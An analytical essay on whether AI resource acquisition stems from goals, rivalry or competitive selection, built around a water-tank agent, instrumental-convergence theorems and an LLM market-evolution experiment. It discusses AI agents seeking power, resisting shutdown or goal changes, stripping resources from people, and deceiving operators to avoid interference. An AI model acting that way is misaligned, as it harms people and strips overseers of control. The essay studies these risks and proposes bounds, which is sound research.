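# Does expansionary behaviour come from an agent's goals or from competitive selection?

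## Three reasons an agent might expand

An organism, firm, state or AI system shows expansionary behaviour when it gathers resources, copies or influence. Biologists have long studied this behaviour in living things, and economists in companies. Writers on the risks of advanced AI took it up because a capable system that kept acquiring land, money and computing power could crowd out humans even if its task was harmless. Some of these writers attribute the behaviour to the agent's goals and others to competition, and those who blame competition often use the word in two different senses.

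### The water tank

Suppose an AI system's only task is to keep a town's water tank full. For some months it opens and closes valves. Then it starts buying land uphill of the tank, then computers, then far more spare pumps than the tank needs, even though the tank is full and nobody asked it to buy anything.

The purchases may follow from the goal itself. Pumps fail and sensors misread, and each extra pump or computer makes an empty tank slightly less likely. An agent that reasons this way would keep buying even if it were the only AI in the world. This is goal-driven expansion, which is expansion an agent would choose even with no rivals.

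An agent expands in response to rivals when it does so only because others could take what it has or block what it wants. For example, the next town's system may have started buying from the same pump supplier. The tank agent would keep only two spares if it could count on getting a third when it needed one, but it cannot, so it buys forty now.

The pumps may also be the result of selection rather than anything in the agent's reasoning. Five hundred towns might have water systems that differ a little in how readily they buy spares. Each year, the towns whose tanks ran dry would switch to a copy of a system that kept its tank full. Systems that overbuy run dry less often, so after ten years most towns would have one. Selected expansion is expansion that becomes common because the types that expand leave more copies or hold more resources, whatever their goals.

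With AI systems this copying often runs through people. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, a proposal to study AI systems much as zoologists study animals, give the example of automated trading: a strategy that makes money spreads when its programmers change employers, or when rivals reverse-engineer it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), a simulation study of agents built on large language models (LLMs), puts the process into a formula. Each user picks a model and a general attitude for it to take, then compares payoffs with a random peer and copies the peer's choice with probability

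1 / (1 + e^(−β × (peer's payoff − own payoff))).

The constant β sets how strongly success attracts imitators. The study sets β to 1, so a user copies a peer who scores one point higher about 73% of the time, and a peer with the same score half the time. Users learn how satisfied the peer is but not what strategy the peer's assistant follows, so if that strategy includes hoarding, hoarding can spread without anyone having chosen it.

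### What "competitive pressure" mixes together

People often say that an agent expands "under competitive pressure", which can mean either that it hoards because of the next town or that agents like it are common because hoarders kept their contracts. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase in both ways. It applies the phrase to an earlier bidding experiment in which agents reflected on their results and rewrote their own instructions to win more contracts, which is close to a deliberate response to rivals. It also applies the phrase to markets like those it simulates, where agents do not know that they have competitors and the population changes anyway.

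How to stop the buying depends on its cause. A firm guarantee of pumps for every town would satisfy an agent that hoards because it fears its neighbour. The guarantee would not change an inherited habit of hoarding, so the towns would instead have to change how they choose which system to copy.

Foresight can make it hard to tell a response to rivals from the effect of selection. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines some powers that spend part of their wealth on things worth having for their own sake, such as art, play and friendship, and others that put everything into growth. Over time the growing powers marginalise the rest. But a power that foresees this may cut back on art and play before anyone has overrun it, immediately producing a result that selection would have taken a long time to produce. That change is a response to rivals, since the power chooses it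 and would not have done so without them, but the power is responding to a forecast of selection.

### Terms

Expansion can mean growth in an absolute amount or growth in a share of the total, and the two can move in opposite directions. If the tank agent goes from 10 pumps to 20 while the region's stock goes from 100 to 400, it has doubled its holdings but halved its share, from 10% to 5%. Bostrom similarly distinguishes two ways a type of agent can lose a competition. It may run out of resources and die out, or it may survive in undiminished numbers but become an ever smaller fraction of the whole. Arguments from selection are mostly about shares, while arguments from goals are mostly about absolute amounts, because the number of pumps a tank needs doesn't depend on how many the region has.

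A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants because it helps with something else. For the tank agent, the full tank is final and the pumps are instrumental. A bounded goal is a final goal that a limited amount of resources can fully satisfy. Some goals seem bounded but are not. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as checking didn't interfere with anything it cared about. "Keep the tank full, as certainly as possible" has the same problem. "Keep the tank full until December with a probability of at least 99%" is much closer to being bounded, because the agent gains nothing by raising the probability above 99%.

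Fitness is the rate at which a type increases its copies or resources in a given environment. It does not measure merit or what the agent wants, and it varies with the environment. Overbuying, for example, raises an agent's fitness where towns penalise it for empty tanks but lowers it where they penalise large bills. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a mathematical model of human and AI populations that affect each other's growth, uses long-run compound growth in a risky environment as the relevant measure. Its results do not require AI systems to reason about human welfare or decide to cooperate. A lineage is a line of agents that pass on a shared design or policy, such as a family of AI models, and it can expand even if each member holds very little.

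A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level and no external rivals. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) lists a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a dominant machine and a stable alliance of leading powers as possible forms. A singleton can contain many agents, some of them competing under its rules. In a multipolar world, several independent powers compete and none can impose rules on the rest. Bostrom suggests that such a world may be unable to solve some basic coordination problems.

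### Telling the explanations apart

Changing the tank agent's circumstances might settle why it buys pumps, which observation alone will not do. One can remove its rivals, change its goal, or prevent copying and inheritance, and each explanation predicts a different pattern of results.

| | Rivals gone, and the agent knows it | New goal that extra resources would not serve | No copying or inheritance |
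|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-driven expansion | Agent keeps expanding | Agent stops | Agent keeps expanding |
| Expansion in response to rivals | Agent stops | Agent stops | Agent keeps expanding while rivals remain |
| Selected expansion | An inherited habit continues | The habit may continue | Expanding types stop becoming more common |

Each test has a limitation. Removing the rivals, for example, works only if the agent believes they are gone and expects no new ones. Bostrom concedes that the reasons for acquiring resources are harder to work out for an agent unsure whether other powerful agents exist.

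Changing an agent's goal helps show whether the goal drives its expansion only if extra resources would do little to serve the new goal. Bostrom argues that resources help with almost any final goal, so a goal-driven agent switched from filling tanks to calculating digits of pi would keep buying computers. A better replacement would be "read the water level at noon, report it and shut down". If the agent still buys computers with that goal, the goal is probably not driving the purchases.

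Even if the test stops copying, a system that keeps its land from year to year can still hold a growing share of the region. A thorough version of the test would therefore also reset every system's holdings.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to isolating selection. They had twenty agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it, using an altered copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no information about the payment rule, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have been responding to rivals. In a market that charged agents for each token (a fragment of text) they produced, average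 output still fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy from 37% to 10%.

To find out how much of this was selection, the experimenters ran a neutral condition in which they removed two random agents each round and replaced them with altered copies of other random agents. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs the rise was not statistically significant, but it may mean that the rewriting step tends to produce more careful prompts. A trait can spread because the copying process tends to produce it, even if it gives no advantage to the agents that carry it.

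The neutral condition also gives a baseline for how much a lineage can grow by chance. On average, the most successful founding lineage made up 93% of the final agents in the market that charged for tokens, 47% in a market that fined wrong answers, and 32% in the neutral condition. Luck alone took one of twenty founding lineages to about a third of the population. Anyone who finds a single family of AI models spreading through a market would need a comparison like this before attributing the spread to selection. These agents bought nothing and made no attempt to multiply, so only their lineage's share of the population expanded.

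### Proximate and ultimate causes

Goal-driven expansion and expansion in response to rivals explain what one agent does, while selected expansion explains why a population contains the agents it does. Biologists have had terms for this difference since 1961, when the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr separated proximate from ultimate causes. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) explains the distinction using Mayr's own example, bird migration. A proximate cause is an immediate influence on the animal, such as the effect of day length on its hormones. An ultimate cause is historical, such as the advantage that migrating gave the bird's ancestors. Mayr thought that many heated disputes in biology came from one side giving a proximate cause and the other an ultimate one, as if only one could be right.

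Two years later the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided each kind of cause in two. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse 2018) presents the result as a grid. The proximate questions concern a trait's mechanism and its development in the individual. The evolutionary questions concern the trait's history and its effect on fitness. Nesse notes that Mayr later preferred "evolutionary" to "ultimate", a word that had caused confusion. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026), on explanations of human evolution, repeats Tinbergen's point that the four answers complement one another. Rahwan and colleagues apply the grid to machines, and it fits the tank agent well enough. The mechanism is the computation that leads the agent to order pumps, and the development is the training that produced that computation. The history is the series of earlier water systems the agent descends from. The effect on fitness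 is how spare pumps affect whether towns keep and copy the system.

Selection may be the reason an agent has the goal it acts on. Suppose an agent's predecessors kept their contracts by stockpiling pumps. If the agent keeps buying pumps after every rival is removed, an observer will conclude that its goals are responsible. That conclusion is correct about the agent but doesn't explain why it has those goals. A single purchase may be driven by the agent's goals or be a response to rivals, and selection can explain why the agent behaves in either way.

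The drives that selection produces depend on what it rewards. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces the drive to acquire resources and keep them from others to the competition in which organisms evolved. It argues that people select AI systems for usefulness, which makes them submissive and even sycophantic, so there is little reason to fear that AI will want to dominate. The premise about organisms is reasonable, but the conclusion about AI assumes that selecting for usefulness produces no other traits. Pilgrim and colleagues give a counterexample to the general assumption that selection has no such side effects. Their token market neither rewarded nor penalised accuracy, but accuracy still collapsed because short answers were more often wrong in the model they used. Towns that select for full tanks could get hoarding in the same way, though results from an arithmetic market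 can't establish whether this would happen in water systems.

Laland and colleagues also object that Mayr treated selection as coming from an environment that the organism leaves unchanged, which is often false. Earthworms, for example, alter the soil and then evolve in the altered soil. The tank agent could change its environment in a similar way. Suppose it buys pumps only to serve its goal, without considering rivals. Pumps become scarce, and neighbouring systems that had kept only two spares now have a reason to stockpile. Those that do not stockpile run dry, and their towns replace them. The agent's goal-driven expansion has then made it a rival to the other systems and put them under selection pressure.

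### What each cause would call for

If an agent expands because of its goal, its builders can address this by changing its design. They can give it a bounded goal, specify how much certainty is enough, or penalize every purchase. This may be difficult, but it only requires changing one system.

Designing an agent to have limited goals does less to prevent expansion when the agent has rivals. An agent that only wants to be 99% sure of a full tank until December may still need forty pumps if its neighbour can buy up the supply. Its goal is as limited as before, but meeting it takes more resources. Guaranteed supply, enforceable property rights or an agreement between the towns would help, but none of these is a property of the agent.

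Selection can replace a well-designed agent without changing it. In the water case, the agent buys two pumps and runs dry in a bad year, and the town replaces it with a system that bought forty. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control this process, because any one power that restrains itself loses ground to powers that do not. The argument assumes that restraint is a disadvantage, which depends partly on the towns. If they drop systems that overspend as quickly as systems that run dry, the restrained design may be fitter.

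## Expansion that comes from an agent's own goals

An agent with no rivals will expand only if its goals give it a reason to, or if it has inherited a habit of expanding. The main argument that goals usually do give such a reason is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue many of the same instrumental goals, including acquiring resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in a 2008 paper on what he called basic AI drives, and Bostrom generalized it in 2012. *Instrumental convergence*, an article explaining the idea, gives the example of a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. Anyone who found it could tell that a technologically advanced species had built it for some purpose, without knowing which one, because so many purposes would call for a machine like that.

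### The argument, premise by premise

Omohundro starts from an agent that always takes the action it predicts will best serve its goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, illustrate his reasoning with a system that wants only paperclips. It will protect itself if it predicts that its destruction would mean fewer paperclips, and it will resist changes to its goal for the same reason. It will also gather resources, since it can make more paperclips with them. For resources, the full argument runs as follows:

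1. The agent has a final goal and takes the actions it expects to serve that goal best.
2. Extra resources raise the chance of achieving most final goals in most situations.
3. So an agent with almost any final goal has some reason to acquire resources.
4. Neither the cost of getting them nor anything else the agent values outweighs that reason.
5. The reason persists however much the agent already has.

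Omohundro and Bostrom mostly defend the second and third steps. An agent that crowds out everyone else needs the fourth and fifth as well.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly divides the thesis into the claims that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money, for example, would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare matter too. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the incentive to seek power one part of a six-premise argument for catastrophe by 2070, and says that agents with problematic objectives will generally have this incentive "other things equal". The fourth step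 concerns whether other things are equal.

### Taking from regions the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument into a mathematical model. Their model divides the universe into regions, each of which can be in various states. At every step the agent allocates resources among the regions and acts in each one. Some actions are possible only with enough resources, and an action may use up resources, return them or produce more. The agent prefers the plan with the highest total score, which is the sum of its scores for each region's final state. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score.

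The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that gives back whatever resources it borrows and at some point yields extra. Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to make but later repay it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about such plans:

- If a cheap lunch is available in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and it doesn't interfere with an optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from that region.
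- If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes some.
- The same is true when the agent does care about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

Suppose the tank agent could lose at most 5 points from anything that happened to a certain meadow, but would gain 9 points from using the meadow's resources elsewhere. The third theorem implies that the agent takes the resources.

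Their worked example is a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it and yields one unit of energy. Flipping a bit between 0 and 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region that reads 000 and is indifferent to one that reads 101. If it leaves the second region alone, it has to burn one of its own bits to flip another, so it can get only a single 1. If it burns all three bits of the second region, it has enough energy to turn 000 into 111. It burns them without any hostility to the second region, because the energy is useful and it doesn't value what is lost.

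Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that plentiful resources elsewhere would not by themselves lead a powerful AI to leave humans alone. An agent with access to the asteroid belt would still gain by taking the Earth too, unless stripping the Earth used more resources than it yielded. They doubt it would use more, since each square meter of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in living matter. In their model, the agent trades with a region's inhabitants only as long as trading gets it more than force would.

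Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds little that is new in the first two theorems, because it was already clear that agents use up things they don't care about, as people do when they grind coffee beans. The third theorem depends on how much weight the agent gives the region where humans live, and Thorstad points out that designers could make that weight large, so that the agent would move resources into the human region instead of out of it. That is a good point about which way resources would flow, but a large weight doesn't make the agent leave people alone. In the Bit Universe, an agent that cares about a region sets as many of that region's bits to 1 as it can and burns nearly all the rest, even if the inhabitants liked the old pattern. The designers would have to get the scoring right as well as the weight.

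The model also assumes that extra resources can never hurt the agent, because it can leave them idle and holding them doesn't lower its score. This simplification is reasonable for studying whether agents will take what is useful, but it leaves out the most likely reason for an agent to stop expanding, which is that having more would make it worse off.

### Counting goals

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues asked what share of possible goals would favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The first leads only to end state A, while the second leads to a room from which the agent can go on to B, C or D. The agent will stay wherever it ends up, and it cares only about the reward there. The rewards for the four states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the second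 door is best three times in four because it leads to three of the four states.

Turner and colleagues' argument doesn't require the rewards to be independent. Any four different rewards, such as 3, 2, 1 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders. The highest reward is at A in 6 of these and at B, C or D in the other 18. The general theorem, as Thorstad presents it, concerns two actions that lead to separate sets of futures, each reachable only through its own action. If one set contains a relabelled copy of the other, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the action with the larger set as favour the other action.

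They also define how much power a state s gives an agent:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the best plan starting from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1, and is higher for agents that give more weight to later rewards. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first door gives a power of 1/2, the average value of one random reward, and the second gives 3/4, the average value of the best of three.

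When being shut down is one of an agent's possible states, most arrangements of the rewards give the agent a reason to avoid it. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around. Thorstad objects that their results concern avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, while the argument about catastrophe depends on a claim about taking power from humans.

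How strongly an agent prefers having more options also depends on how easy it is to satisfy. Suppose one end state is worth 1 to the agent and the others are worth nothing. If the good state is equally likely to be any of the four, the agent has a reason to prefer the second door three times in four. Now suppose three states are worth 1 and only one is worth nothing. Both doors offer a good ending unless the bad state is A, so the agent has a reason to prefer the second door only one time in four. The rest of the time it has no reason to prefer either. An agent that would be content with most outcomes therefore gains much less from keeping its options open, even if its goal is chosen just as randomly.

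### What the counting leaves out

The number of end states depends on how one describes them. Suppose shutdown comes in thirty versions that differ only in which indicator light stays on. Thirty of the 33 end states are now behind the first door, so by the same reasoning about 91% of agents would choose to shut down. Thorstad makes this objection with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it might spend its time counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Anyone who accepts this has an easy way to make AI systems safe. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, but then one can no longer rely on the counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

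The second answer is surely better, and it weakens the theorem as a forecast. A defender of the theorem could say that the things a running agent might do differ in ways that matter to many goals, while indicator lights matter to hardly any. That is probably true, but it is a claim about what goals agents are likely to have, and it needs support from outside the theorem.

Drawing conclusions about any particular agent raises a related problem. If an agent's reward for A is 3 and its rewards for B, C and D are lower, it takes the first door. The 18 arrangements that would have sent it through the second door don't affect its choice. They would matter if a slightly different training process could easily have produced one of them, but Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues give no reason to think so. Turner has since raised doubts too. A warning on *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*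 calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an AI's goals, because during training a reward mostly determines how strongly each example changes the system. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner argues that predicting bad outcomes requires assumptions about how an AI chooses among plans, as well as facts about which plans would work.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow tries to assume as little as possible about an agent's desires, treating them as random and using decision theory to work out what follows. According to Thorstad, the results support only a few convergent tendencies: keeping options open, keeping one's present goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Acquiring power over people is not among them. Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could close off options, for instance by leaving the agent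 with fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad also argues that real AI systems won't have crude goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumors so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available, and it refused on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. The exchange shows that a language model can interpret an instruction better than Russell's imaginary system did. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do in the middle of a long task with tools, which experiments would have to test.

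### How much survives

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to identify the defensible part of the thesis. Tarsney measures power by the range of "lotteries" an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The agent maximizes expected utility and has random final goals, subject to three conditions: no outcome is more likely than another to be the one the agent values, every pattern of preferences is possible, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

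Convergence then comes in three strengths, in which a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other one, more likely to choose it, or certain to choose it. If the more powerful position offers every lottery the other one does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it, but not certain to, because the extra lotteries may be of no use to it. If the position widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get there. More money, energy or computing power might widen its range this way by improving its chances at whatever it tried.

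Tarsney admits that applying this to resources takes considerable idealization, and that most real choices open some possibilities while closing others. A tank agent that spends its savings on land can no longer spend them on pumps. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power will predict what random agents do. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and dislikes one prefers the first position, because a good outcome is then certain, while the second position gives it a probability of only 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives that outcome a probability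 of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

These difficulties mostly disappear for an agent that could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing could be better for an agent that maximizes expected utility, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. It would tempt most such agents, unless their prospects without it were already very good or they had to give up a great deal to seek it. Tarsney expects the thesis to be much less informative in a multipolar world, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power and trying for it is dangerous. So the argument from goals is strongest for a single dominant agent, and in a world of many powers it must be supplemented by the other two explanations.

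One agent can gain power without another losing it. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and they are all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. One person's gain in power would be another's loss only if they wanted different things and were unwilling to give way.

*Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, October 2026) makes a more sweeping criticism. It argues that people have used the term so loosely that it may never have made a meaningful prediction, and it suspects that nobody can repair the definition. Arepo thinks the thesis still has a large influence on forecasts of AI takeover, even though it belongs to a class of predictions that were made before there was any evidence and mostly turned out wrong. The complaint about definitions goes too far, because Tarsney's are precise enough to prove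 theorems with. The complaint about prediction is stronger, because the precise versions don't predict what a real agent would do in many of the choices it would face, as Tarsney acknowledges. The thesis gives a reason to check whether an AI system is acquiring things it doesn't need, but it can't be used to calculate how likely that is.

### Wanting the resource itself

An agent can also come to want resources for their own sake, not just as a means to something else. Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys and also picked up the goal of collecting keys. When it was put in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, and kept cutting as fast as it could in places where this destroyed the forest. Thorstad notes that these agents were very simple, and expects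 such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments.

Brad Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that reinforcement learning, and the character a model takes on in training, can leave it with tendencies to seek power that don't serve any further goal. A model that is excellent at hacking but bad at judging whether a larger plan makes sense might then carry out dangerous steps of a plan with no chance of succeeding. This would still be goal-driven expansion, but limiting the model's official goal would not remove these tendencies. For example, an agent told to fill a tank might keep acquiring pumps after the tank is full because it has come to value owning them.

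A limited goal might not stay limited. Omohundro's reasoning implies that it should, since an agent that only wants a full tank until December has a reason to prevent anyone from giving it larger ambitions. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a philosophy paper written with Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes this reasoning. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent doesn't break that requirement by dropping a goal, since it no longer has that goal. If this is right, rationality alone won't keep an agent's goals modest. But an agent that cares about what happens to the tank later could still have good reason to keep caring, because its future self will help keep the tank full.

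### How many pumps are enough

The fifth step of the argument, that the reason to acquire more never runs out, is easiest to examine with numbers. Suppose each of the tank agent's pumps fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and the tank stays full as long as one pump works. A full tank is worth 100 points and a pump costs 1. With n pumps the agent's expected score is

100 × (1 − 0.1ⁿ) − n.

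| Pumps | Chance of a full tank | Points the last pump adds, before its cost | Score if a pump costs 1 | Score if pumps are free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90 | 89 | 90 |
| 2 | 99% | 9 | 97 | 99 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.9 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.09 | 95.99 | 99.99 |

The second pump adds 9 points and costs 1, so the agent buys it. The third adds only 0.9, so the agent stops at two. If pumps cost nothing, every extra pump would be worth having, and the agent would never stop buying them, even though its goal can never be worth more than 100 points. The goal is the same in both cases, so the agent stops at two because of the cost.

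Even a small penalty per pump limits how many the agent adds. It adds three if each pump loses it 0.1 points, and five if each loses it 0.001. If the penalty is 1 point but a full tank is worth a million times as much as before, it adds eight. The numbers stay low because each pump removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk, and not every resource works so well. If k computers, all checking the sensors, reduce the chance of failure to 1/k, an agent that loses c points per computer will add about √(100/c) of them, which is 10 if the penalty is 1 point and 1,000 if it is 0.0001. A resource with a very small penalty and slowly diminishing returns can keep even a modest agent acquiring more for a long time.

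The cost also has to apply to everything the agent might acquire. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a power cut that stops all the pumps at once. A third pump would not help, but a generator would raise the agent's chance of success by almost 2 percentage points. If the cost applies to pumps but not to generators, land or computers, the agent will stop acquiring pumps and acquire those instead.

A money budget isn't enough to stop the agent from expanding either. If it can rent out its spare pumps for as much as they cost, it gets its money back and can buy more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch", and it is why their agent strips any region that yields more resources than it takes to exploit. A lone agent will stop only if its goal penalises holding or using resources, even when it recovers what it spent on them. The penalty has to be part of the agent's own score, so the town's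 water bill doesn't restrain an agent whose score leaves the bill out.

### Kinds of bound

People who want to limit an AI's ambitions have proposed several kinds of bound, some on what the agent wants and some on how it chooses. For an agent alone with its tank, they would look like this:

| Kind of bound | The tank agent's version |
|---|---|
| Satiable utility | A full tank is worth 100 points and nothing is worth more |
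| Finished task | Fill the tank once, then stop |
| Time limit | Only the water level before December counts |
| Satisficing | Accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success |
| Quantilizing | Choose at random from the best tenth of the plans a human manager might adopt |
| Impact penalty | Lose points for changes to the world outside the tank |
| Deference to an overseer | Buy only what the overseer permits, and stop when told |

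The pump calculation already uses satiable utility, which didn't stop the agent when pumps were free. Thorstad lists bounded utility among the ways to stop an agent from robbing one region to serve another. It helps by making the gains from further robbery small, but something still has to outweigh those gains for the agent to stop.

A task that can be finished has the same weakness. The agent can over-prepare before it fills the tank and keep checking afterwards, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips. Such a task works better if it includes shutting down and gives the agent no credit for becoming more certain that it succeeded.

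A time limit removes the reason for slow investments. If solar panels take 60 days to generate as much energy as went into making them, an agent whose goal ends in 30 days has no use for them. But it will take free pumps on the first day as readily as an agent with no deadline, and it has no reason to care what its purchases do to the town in January, after the goal has ended.

Satisficing means accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace the idea to the economist Herbert Simon in 1956. With a threshold of 99%, two pumps are enough, so the agent has no reason to buy a third, but it also has no reason not to. If pumps are free and it picks at random from all the plans with between 2 and 1,000 pumps, it will buy 501 on average. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a worse case, in which the agent builds a powerful second agent to do the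 job. This is a very reliable way to pass the threshold, and nothing in the satisficing rule limits the second agent. A small penalty for each resource used would make the agent prefer two pumps, provided the penalty also applied to whatever the second agent used.

The threshold can also be harder to meet when the agent is unsure how reliable the pumps are. If it thinks failure rates of 10% and 20% are equally likely, its confidence that at least one of two pumps will work is 97.5%. To get above 99%, it has to buy a third pump or find out more about the pumps.

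Quantilizing, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed, limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. The agent ranks actions that people might plausibly take by how well they serve its goal, then chooses at random from the top fraction q. Suppose that of 1,000 human managers, 600 would buy one pump, 390 would buy two, nine would buy three and one would buy 400. If pumps are free, a maximizer copies the manager who would buy 400. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 managers who would buy the most, so it has a 1% chance of buying 400 pumps and a 90% chance of buying two.

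In general, a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to do something as the people it starts from, or ten times as likely in this case. This holds even if nobody has put a price on pumps, so quantilizing is an exception to the rule that a bound needs a cost. The restraint comes from the managers, perhaps because they had bills to pay. But the bound applies to each choice separately, and over 100 independent choices of this kind, the chance of buying 400 pumps at least once is about 63%. The agent will also hoard pumps if the managers do.

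An impact penalty subtracts points from the agent's score for its effects on the world. If it takes off 1 point per pump, the agent with free pumps stops at two, as it did when it had to pay. But it is hard to list everything that counts as impact, and anything left off the list goes unpenalised. One of Thorstad's suggestions needs no list: the agent estimates the probability that humans would judge an action morally non-catastrophic, and multiplies the action's value by that probability. Buying two pumps might score 99 × 0.999, or about 98.9. Seizing a hospital's water supply to be almost certain of a full tank might score 100 × 0.2, or 20. This works well against spectacular wrongs, but does much less to stop the agent from buying a fifth or fiftieth pump, which nobody would call a catastrophe.

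A deferential agent lets an overseer decide how many pumps it may buy. If the overseer allows only two, the agent stops at two as long as it obeys. An agent that cares only about the tank has a reason to disobey, because more pumps would improve its chances, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that such a system might deceive its operators to keep them from interfering. But that reason is weak if the goal is satiable. With two pumps installed, the agent already expects 99 of a possible 100 points, so disobeying can gain it at most 1, and a penalty of more than 1 point would be enough to deter it. Carl Shulman has made a related case about AIs that need few resources to be satisfied. If the agent's score rose without limit as it added pumps, no fixed penalty would be enough.

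## How rivals give a bounded agent reasons to expand

A tank agent that has to pay for its pumps stops at two when it has no rivals. Suppose the next town's system draws on the same well and could take over the well. A full tank is still worth 100 points, but the two pumps are useless without water, so the agent starts to spend on things it had no use for before, such as a fence, a lawyer and an option on the land around the well. Selection plays no part here, because nobody is copying or replacing water systems.

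### A contest over one well

Economists often model such struggles with a formula that Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study lobbying. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the agent spends a, its rival spends x and the well is worth V, the agent keeps the well with probability a/(a + x) and expects to score

V × a/(a + x) − a.

One more point of spending raises the first term by Vx/(a + x)². The agent should keep spending until that gain falls to 1, which is what the point costs. Solving Vx/(a + x)² = 1 for a gives its best response:

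a = √(Vx) − x.

With V = 100 and a rival that spends 4, the agent does best by spending √400 − 4 = 16. It then keeps the well 80% of the time and expects to score 64. Matching the rival's 4 would give it even odds and an expected score of 46.

| Rival spends | Agent's best response | Chance of keeping the well | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 81 |
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
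| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The rival can make the same calculation. If it also values the well at 100 points, its best response to the agent's 16 is to spend 24. The agent's best response to that is almost 25, and they settle at 25 each. Each then has an even chance of keeping the well and expects to gain 25 points. Together they have spent 50 points without making the well any bigger.

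Both would prefer to spend 1 each, which would leave each with an expected 49. But if the rival kept to that agreement, the agent could spend 9 and expect 81. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* defines costly conflict as a result that every party likes less than some other available result, and asks why intelligent, rational agents would ever engage in it. In this contest, they do so because neither can hold the other to an agreement to spend 1.

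The agent's limited goal does restrain its spending. Its best response never exceeds 25, a quarter of what the well is worth, and falls once the rival spends more than 25. Adding rivals does not make each one spend more. Ten equal rivals would spend 9 each, although their total of 90 would use up nearly all of the well's value.

With this restraint, the agent usually loses the well if the rival values it more than the agent does. If the rival values it at 400, the agent spends 16 points, the rival spends 64, and the agent keeps the well one time in five. If the rival values it at 10,000, the agent spends about 1 point and loses the well 99% of the time. A bounded agent can stay small next to a much more ambitious one, but in this model it usually loses what it was trying to protect.

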